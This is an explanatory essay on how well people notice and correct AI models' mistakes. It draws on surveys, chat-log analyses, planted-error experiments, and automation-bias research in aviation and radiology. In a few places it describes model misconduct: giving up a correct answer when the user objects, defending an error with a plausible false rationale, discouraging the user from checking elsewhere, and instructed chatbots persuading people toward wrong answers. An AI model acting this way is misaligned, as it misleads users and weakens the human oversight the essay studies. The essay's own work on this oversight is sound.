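# Protecting users' ability to notice and correct an AI model's mistakes

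## What does it take to catch a model's mistake?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks on a computer, but they also make mistakes. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) trace unreliable answers to invented facts (hallucinations), poor logic and common human misconceptions, and warn that users may base decisions on false answers. Developers test their models before release but do not read each reply before it reaches a user, so the person who asked the question is often the only one who can notice that the answer is wrong. Whether that person notices depends on their knowledge and time, and on how the model words its answer, what sources it attaches and how it responds to an objection.

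People help keep AI systems from doing harm by catching errors while they use a model and by supplying the judgements that shape it. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. When a rater overlooks a mistake and rates the output highly, training makes similar mistakes more likely. For systems in use, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that human oversight can reduce the risks in high-risk settings only if people reliably detect errors. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers that just including a person in an automated decision is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

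Paul Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility* is an early statement of the idea that an AI system should itself help people find its faults. Christiano, an alignment researcher, wanted AI systems to help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct any mistakes he had made, stay informed about the AI's behaviour and avoid unpleasant surprises, among other things. Others had often discussed corrigibility in terms of narrow behaviours, such as respecting an off-switch, but he used the word as broadly as he could. He argued that developers need not get a system's values exactly right at the start if the system helps them fix what is wrong.

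That argument depends on people noticing what is wrong. Christiano responds to the worry about manipulation by saying that a system can easily predict that its overseer would object to being misled. This is a fair reply when a system is considering a deceptive plan, but it helps less with an ordinary error, where there is no plan to object to and the overseer sees nothing wrong. He also grants that learned corrigibility can fail like other learned behaviour and is not adequate protection by itself.

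### A wrong deadline

Suppose a café owner receives a tax assessment that she thinks is too high and asks a model how long she has to object. The reply reads: "You have 60 days from the date of the notice, according to the tax office's official guidance." The real limit is 30 days, and she is on day 12.

The café owner's case is invented, but errors like it are common. In *¡Ay, yai, AI! Another Horror Story* (2026), the appellate lawyer Benjamin Shatz reports typing three versions of a question about appealing an arbitration order in California into Google. The AI-written summary gave a deadline of 20 days each time, but Shatz gives it as 60 days in the column's opening line. A lawyer who believed the summary would hurry unnecessarily, whereas the café owner would lose her right to object.

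To avoid that, five things have to happen:

1. She suspects that the answer may be wrong.
2. She decides to check it.
3. She finds evidence.
4. She judges the evidence correctly.
5. She gets the answer corrected, along with anything she has already built on it.

For most users, the chance of catching an error is roughly the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Some people skip a step, as an accountant might by looking up every deadline out of habit, suspicious or not. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the user catches 59% of errors. At 80%, the figure falls to 33%. The weakest step also limits how much improving the others can help. A user who decides to check only 30% of the time, but succeeds at each other step 90% of the time, catches about 20% of errors. Perfect evidence would raise that to 22%, while doubling her rate of checking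 would raise it to 39%.

A user needs a reason to doubt an answer, and the reply about the 60 days gives her none. It is specific and fluent, and it names an authority. A model could give her a reason by stating its doubt, provided its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers call this match calibration, so a calibrated model's claims made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If a model words its guesses the same way as the claims it is sure of, the user has to find the weak answers by other means. Even after she starts to doubt the figure of 60, it may still influence her judgement, an effect called anchoring. She was also hoping for more time, and agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

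Checking an answer takes effort, which is usually unnecessary because most answers are right. Users may also skip the check because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence themselves. A model can reinforce this bias by adding that there is no need to call the tax office, or just by moving on and offering to draft the objection.

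*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence on how often users question a model's answers. It covers 489,283 model replies from two large collections of real conversations, each paired with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases and otherwise carried on. The transcripts don't show whether users looked the matter up elsewhere, so this figure measures only visible doubt and probably understates checking. An AI classifier labelled the messages, and one human reviewer agreed with it about nine times in ten in samples of those it had marked as checks or challenges.

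Once the café owner decides to check, she needs something to check against. The most convenient is an inspectable source, meaning a link or document she can open. Phrases such as "studies show" or "the tax office's official guidance" don't give her anything to open. Biswas and Lin found wording that invokes research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the replies and a written web address in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The gap is still very wide after allowing for two problems with the data: their detector for authority wording was right only about two times in three, which brings the ratio nearer to 16 to 1, and the exported records had lost some links that users may have seen on screen.

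She might instead ask the model "Are you sure?", but the reply would come from the same system that made the claim. Shatz's three searches illustrate the problem, since he reworded the question and still got the same answer of 20 days.

A chatbot can link to a source that contradicts it and still leave the user with no obvious way to tell which is right. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a man booking a flight after his grandmother's death that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot gave him ninety days, according to Business Law Today, but its reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests after travel. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct information there. CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot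 gave a B.C. man the wrong information* that the tribunal member rejected this argument because the airline had not explained why the page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

A persuasive explanation makes the ranking harder. If the café owner finds a page that gives 30 days, the model might make the plausible but false claim that the shorter limit applies only to companies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar conversation, in which a model that had argued for the right answer four times in a row then persuaded a participant to give up a correct one.

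She then has to get the answer corrected, so she tells the model that the tax office's page gives 30 days. The model may defend its answer or discourage her from calling an adviser for a second opinion. It may also give way at once, which looks like success but might be capitulation, which means dropping a correct answer because the user objects, without new evidence. She is right in this case, but if the model gives way to every objection, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and she may wonder which answer to believe. If she has already put day 60 in her calendar and told her bookkeeper, correcting the answer in the chat won't fix either of those. A mistake that is still in the work when someone uses it is an escaped error, and the tax office will go by the date on her tax objection, whatever the chat ended up saying.

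### Counting misses and false alarms

Researchers need a score to compare how well users catch errors, or how easy different models make it to catch them. The share of errors caught is a bad score on its own, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a reader flags the ones they think are wrong. The reader's miss rate is the share of the 10 wrong answers they fail to flag. Their false-alarm rate is the share of the 90 correct answers they flag.

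| Reader | Wrong answers flagged (of 10) | Right answers flagged (of 90) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts (of 100) | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90 | 0 |
| Distrusts everything | 10 | 90 | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Reads carefully | 8 | 9 | 20% | 10% | 89 | 2.1 |
| Equally able, warier | 9 | 18 | 10% | 20% | 81 | 2.1 |
| Has good sources open | 9 | 9 | 10% | 10% | 90 | 2.6 |

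The reader who distrusts everything catches every error, but her flags don't help her tell which answers are wrong. Each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong both before and after she flags it. To use any of them safely, she must work out all 100 herself, as she would have done without the model. The careful reader's flags are much more informative, because 8 of the 17 answers he flags, or 47%, are wrong.

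Counting correct verdicts has the opposite problem, because it can reward a reader who never objects. Most answers are right, so that reader scores 90, one point more than the careful reader who found eight of the ten errors.

Sensitivity avoids both problems. It measures how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, apart from how readily they object. The measure comes from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for decisions on uncertain evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the formula d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. For the careful reader, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 2.1. The warier reader misses half as many errors but has the same d', because he objects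 on weaker evidence and is no better at telling wrong from right. Only the reader with good sources has become more sensitive.

The formula has no finite value for the two extreme readers, because z of 0% or 100% is infinite. The table gives them zeros because they flag right and wrong answers at the same rate. The same problem arises in practice because a checking test usually contains few errors, so a reader may catch all or none of them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* by adding half a case to each count, and they advise estimating sensitivity over several tasks.

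How readily a person should object depends on the stakes. Under Peh and colleagues' rule, a reader should flag an answer when the evidence is more typical of a wrong answer than of a right one by at least a certain factor. The factor is the odds that an answer is right, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss (each harm includes losing the benefit that the correct verdict would have brought). With nine right answers for every wrong one and equal harms, the factor is 9, and vague unease is not enough to object. If a missed deadline does ninety times as much harm as a needless look at the tax office's website, the factor falls to 0.1, and the café owner should check even an answer that looks ten times more typical of a right one. That much distrust is sensible and takes little effort for a single high-stakes question, but applying it to all 100 answers would waste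 the model's help.

The relative skill of person and model also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in the same framework, similarly concludes that a neutral tendency works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, while a readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate.

### Trust, reliance and detection

Studies of people working with AI often report one of three outcomes, trust, reliance or error detection, as if it also measured the other two. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how they feel about a system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's answer. Error detection is telling wrong answers from right ones. The café owner might distrust the model and still use its date because it is late and the tax office is closed, or she might trust it but look up the deadline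 anyway and find the mistake.

Jones and colleagues found that people can have some sense that a model is unreliable and still be persuaded by it. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions, many of them about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants got a helpful model, which was right in the opening conversations, and others got an unhelpful one, which was always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, with no reliable difference between the two. Yet people's ratings of the assistant partly tracked its quality.

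Researchers usually describe poor reliance on a model as either overreliance, accepting its output when it is wrong, or underreliance, rejecting its output when it is right. Counting both is useful, but neither count shows whether a user noticed a mistake. Suppose the café owner already believed, wrongly, that she had 60 days. If the model confirms this and she keeps her answer, a simple tally records overreliance, although the model didn't change her answer. If she was instead sure of 30 days and ignored the reply without reading it, she is counted as having resisted the model's error, although she never saw it.

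Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and criticized the traditional measures, the most common of which was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 of the studies. Newer studies record the person's own answer before showing the advice and look only at cases where the two differ, which excludes cases where the person already agreed with the advice. This design still measures only a choice between two answers. To learn whether users can find errors, researchers have to ask them to mark the errors and include correct answers for them to leave alone. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones, because a test that scores only the errors caught rewards users who are suspicious of everything.

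### Catching the next error

Next month the café owner may get a different notice and be given another wrong date for it, perhaps by a different model or a person. Whether she catches that mistake depends on what she learned from this one. If the model had quietly replaced 60 with 30, today's deadline would be safe, but she would have learned nothing about where such limits appear or how to read them. A reply that sent her to the relevant line of the notice might have taken her two more minutes and left her able to check the next notice herself.

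Measuring performance only while the assistant is running cannot distinguish between these. That requires an unaided test, which measures how well a person detects errors after the AI assistance has been taken away. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial assessment of how well people work with AI, use a related format in which candidates complete a piece of work with the model, then answer questions about it without the model. This tests their understanding of the work minutes later. Testing the café owner would mean waiting the month, then giving her a new notice with a new mistake in the advice.

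## How often do users accept wrong answers, and does seeing an answer first make it worse?

Most people say they check what a model tells them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check its results, 75% said they do at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, while 18% just said no.

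These answers probably overstate how often people look for errors. Some respondents meant that they reread the text for grammar and tone, and only a quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who do this will miss errors that are hard to spot. The café owner's 60 days, for example, looked normal. People who don't check said the task was unimportant or they had come to trust the tool, and some said checking defeats the purpose of using a quick tool. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users visibly questioned fewer than three in ten checkable answers.

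Researchers measure how often people accept wrong answers by planting the errors themselves. Surveys and chat logs don't show this, because nobody has marked which answers were wrong.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's attempt at one question. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer that comes easily to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

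Participants with access to AI had a ChatGPT window beside each question. They could ask it as much as they liked, or ignore it, before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, with or without a chatbot. Those without it got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it.

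Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly the other 7.1%. Shaw and Nave call the first outcome "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 73% figure, which leaves out the questions on which people never opened the chat and includes many people who would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. People consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the questions where it was set to be wrong. If an unopened chat window has no effect, the 14-point fall implies a loss of about 27 correct answers for every 100 wrong replies that people read, which is still large but far below 73.

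Time pressure made people worse at resisting wrong answers. With a limit of 30 seconds per question, they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases. People who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to adopt its wrong answers.

The third experiment tested whether people do better when they have a reason to be careful. Half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had requested from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They were also slightly more likely to follow the chatbot when it was right (92.2% against 87.6%). If a rejection counts as a flag, their sensitivity (d') was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group, so they were better at telling wrong answers from right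 ones and not just warier.

Even with incentives and feedback, people got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave introduced the incentives and feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Feedback probably accounts for much of the combined effect, since it shows people directly that the chatbot is often wrong. Jones and colleagues' participants also learned to resist a bad model only when they found out the correct answers. Ordinary users rarely get feedback like this. The café owner, for example, would discover the real deadline only when the tax office rejected her objection.

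### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but sometimes the best response to a hard question is "I don't know", and people who say so still have a reason to look the answer up. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this response in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that few online texts mention, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

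The effect was largest in the second experiment, where people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could ask for its answer. In the other experiments without money at stake, the rate of declining fell from 17–36% to 1–6%. Across all of these groups, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. One experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

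In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as an AI summary does above search results. Some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the number of right answers and declined questions per 100 questions, and the rest were wrong answers.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
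|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1 | 7 | 92 |
| No AI, money at stake | 39 | 27 | 34 |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7 | 14 | 79 |

When people had no money at stake, showing them the AI's answer added 54 wrong answers per 100 questions. About 34 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer. Putting money at stake doubled the number of right answers people gave with the AI present, although the advice was the same. Evidently, some people could have given a better answer but didn't when no money was at stake.

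### What overreliance looks like from outside

Both sets of experiments used short questions, but people often use models for longer work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a GPT-4 chatbot with plausible misinformation planted in its replies. Participants ranked survival items by importance, summarized an article and planned a trip, while a browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting. The researchers then compared these records with how much misinformation ended up in each person's final work.

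People who let through fewer false claims tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let through more skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the model's replies. Some of them doubted a false claim and asked a follow-up question, but they asked the same chatbot that had made the mistake and then accepted the claim anyway.

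These are correlations, so they don't show that stopping people from copying and pasting would make them catch more errors. The researchers also told participants to use the model and set time limits that made its help necessary, which probably encouraged reliance. Still, software could use such patterns to decide when to suggest checking an answer, without interrupting everyone. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a focus-group study without planted errors, software engineering students described something similar. One student said their AI tool changed so many things at once that it was hard to know whether it was on the right track. Some students stopped evaluating the AI's output and relied on it even more when they got stuck.

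### Is the first answer an anchor?

A model usually answers within seconds, often before the user has formed a view, so its answer may act as an anchor that pulls the user's judgment toward it. Tversky and Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974. In one of their experiments, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The anchoring index, which is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, was therefore 20/55, or 0.36, where 0 would mean no effect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring as one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions.

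Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. People may start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a number that seems plausible, so they tend to stop too soon. Or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it. A café owner who has just read "60 days" might notice a line about 60 days on the tax office's website and fail to see that it concerns a different procedure.

Unlike a number on a wheel, a model's answer is usually good evidence, so users can move towards it without being anchored. A better test gives everyone the same information and changes only the order in which they see it, since someone who is only weighing the evidence should reach the same conclusion either way.

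In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and user reviews of a product, then rated their attitude to it and their intention to buy it. The summary influenced both ratings more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. This is consistent with people anchoring on the AI summary. But the participants were forming opinions, which have no correct answer, so the result doesn't show that they failed to notice mistakes.

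Experiments on advice usually ask people for their own answer first, and the results look quite different. Researchers often measure how far people then move towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice measures the shift on a continuous scale. If the café owner first guesses 30 days, sees the model's 60 and settles on 40, she has moved 10 of the 30 days between the two answers, a weight of one third. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser, even when averaging the two answers would be more accurate. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a similar result, in which 89 participants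 used advice from seven artificial advisers less than they could have.

So people seem to take too little advice in one kind of experiment and far too much in the other. The order may be part of the reason, because a person's own first answer can also act as an anchor. But the tasks and advisers differ too, so comparing separate experiments can't settle whether order matters. Researchers also can't calculate a switch fraction without first asking people for their own answer, which may itself reduce reliance. Studies that use this measure may therefore understate how much people depend on a chatbot that answers straight away.

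Answering first does not guarantee that users will reject a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues' participants answered the questions first, yet the unhelpful model still often persuaded those who got no feedback. That model could argue for its answer, so participants faced a harder test than users who only see a suggestion on a screen.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether three versions of it reduced overreliance on AI. In the first, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

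Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants worked without it, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people.

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people working alone on the same questions. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27% and reduced the share who followed the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%. It recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

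The three versions did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that having people answer first works better than making them pause. It was also too small to rule out a moderate difference, since only about 44 people tried each version and each person saw three wrong suggestions. But Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation.

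Forcing did not improve accuracy overall. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. If people caught more errors but did no better overall, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, but this estimate is rough and the true drop could be close to zero.

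People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), though not more difficult. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from forcing, but they also liked and trusted those designs less than the simple ones. In general, people caught the AI's mistakes best in the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose designs by user ratings would tend to drop the ones that help people catch errors.

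Later tests have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations that left them some of the work reduced their overreliance on wrong suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

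In Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, people had to press a button to see a language model's answer, while in the fifth it appeared automatically. With no money at stake, people said "I don't know" to 2% of the questions when they had to press the button and 1% when they didn't, and they got 11% and 7% right. The comparison is loose because the two experiments had different participants, but the button clearly did not restore people's caution, since they pressed it for more than five of the six questions on average.

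### Is it a mistake to follow the model?

Following a model that is usually right is often sensible, so an experiment that makes it wrong half the time will make sensible people look careless. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice, and their results support this. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would help on average whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 69%, compared with 46% alone.

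Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence by using a model that was nearly always wrong, so that following it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but the participants did not know how bad it was. Someone who believes that chatbots know a lot about films has good reason to drop a shaky guess, and confidence of 76 out of 100 is about right for a person who thinks the AI is correct three times in four. The effect of money is harder to defend as sensible delegation. The money gave participants no new information about the AI's reliability, yet they asked for advice less often and got more answers right, which suggests that some of the earlier deference came from not trying very hard.

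The studies also planted errors much more often than many users will encounter them. Marcoccia and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered their film questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. If people adopt 73% of the wrong answers they read, they will adopt a wrong answer in about 37% of consultations with a model that is wrong half the time, but in less than 4% with a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

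A low error rate also weakens the case for cognitive forcing. By rough figures from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing raises users' accuracy by 19 points when the AI's suggestion is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the suggestion is right. The two effects balance when the AI is wrong about a fifth of the time. At an error rate of 5%, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points, so it would make sense only where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving it for the small share of decisions where it is likely to make a difference. A tax deadline is a good candidate, and a chatbot could ask the café owner what her notice says before it offers a number.

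Having good reasons to follow a model doesn't make users better at catching its mistakes. The 73% was measured among people who had several chances to see the chatbot give wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct. People might doubt such advice even less, in which case they would encounter fewer errors but miss a larger share of them.

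## Why do people check less when a machine is usually right?

Psychologists studied people who supervise reliable machines long before chatbots existed, often in simulated aircraft cockpits. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it, as the café owner would if she put day 60 in her calendar while the notice on her desk gave 30 days. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't warn of it, as she would if a model checked her tax return without mentioning a missing invoice and she concluded that nothing was missing.

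### Students and pilots

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simple simulator. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* gives the details. The students kept a target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point or a gauge moved into the red, which happened 100 times. Half of the students also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the students that the computer could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were.

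Students without the computer missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 41%. Students with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Overall, though, they responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Someone who did whatever the computer said would have got 88 right, which is also better than working alone.

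The students underrated the computer, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain why they checked less. Those who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors of both kinds. Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort when they share a task.

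Warnings did little to help. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions for some of them, told some they must verify every instruction, and had some work in pairs. None of this reliably reduced either kind of error. A lesson about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did cut the number of wrong instructions that students obeyed, from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they overlooked as many unannounced events as before. A missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people no moment at which to check. The "Verify" label, like the notice under many chatbots that the model can make mistakes, appears with every message, so it doesn't show which message is wrong.

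Airline pilots made the same errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, though they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

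*Automation Bias*, another study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that the pilots tended to remember seeing expected signs that had not been there. This is another reason to be wary of surveys in which most people say they check AI output. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

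Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's follow-up, however, suggests that a good lesson can reduce it. Their main explanation is that people monitor a machine less when other tasks compete for their attention. This could explain why the students who underrated the computer still missed events, since they were busy steering.

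### Doctors given wrong suggestions

In medicine, an AI system may mark a suspicious area on a scan or suggest a diagnosis, and a doctor makes the decision. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested how much wrong suggestions affect that decision. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were shown a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

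| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice. Everyone also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, similarly compares physicians who receive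 some wrong advice from a language model with physicians who receive only correct advice. The physicians are free to ignore the model.

In a smaller study, ten people who read mammograms for screening programmes worked through a set of cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% alone but only 39% with the AI.

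The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. On these cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with the AI. These changes are small compared with the doubling of the miss rate, so readers may have looked at the right places and decided not to act. With the AI, their false alarm rate on healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked also fell from 79% to 61%. Readers may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious, but the study had only 14 cases of each kind.

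Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. That result comes from just 30 ratings by a handful of people, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts too. Experts may resist wrong advice best when they can form their own opinion from the image in front of them with little extra effort.

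### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, even without a machine advising them. Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in the 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, and other researchers have since found it in tasks such as reading medical scans and screening baggage. The effect matters for AI because the mistakes users are looking for become rarer as models improve.

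Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, knowing the proportion of each in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, because a vote tends to repeat a mistake that most people make.

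Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Of the images that the platform wanted labelled, 20% showed cancerous cells. Participants also labelled feedback images, which had known answers and were mixed in with the others, and learned straight away whether they were right. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the feedback images for some people and 50% for others.

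People who got the 20% feedback missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. Those who got the 50% feedback missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The unlabelled images contained the same share of cancerous cells in both cases, so the difference came from what people had got used to seeing. If this carries over to language models, months of correct answers would make a user slower to object to a wrong one.

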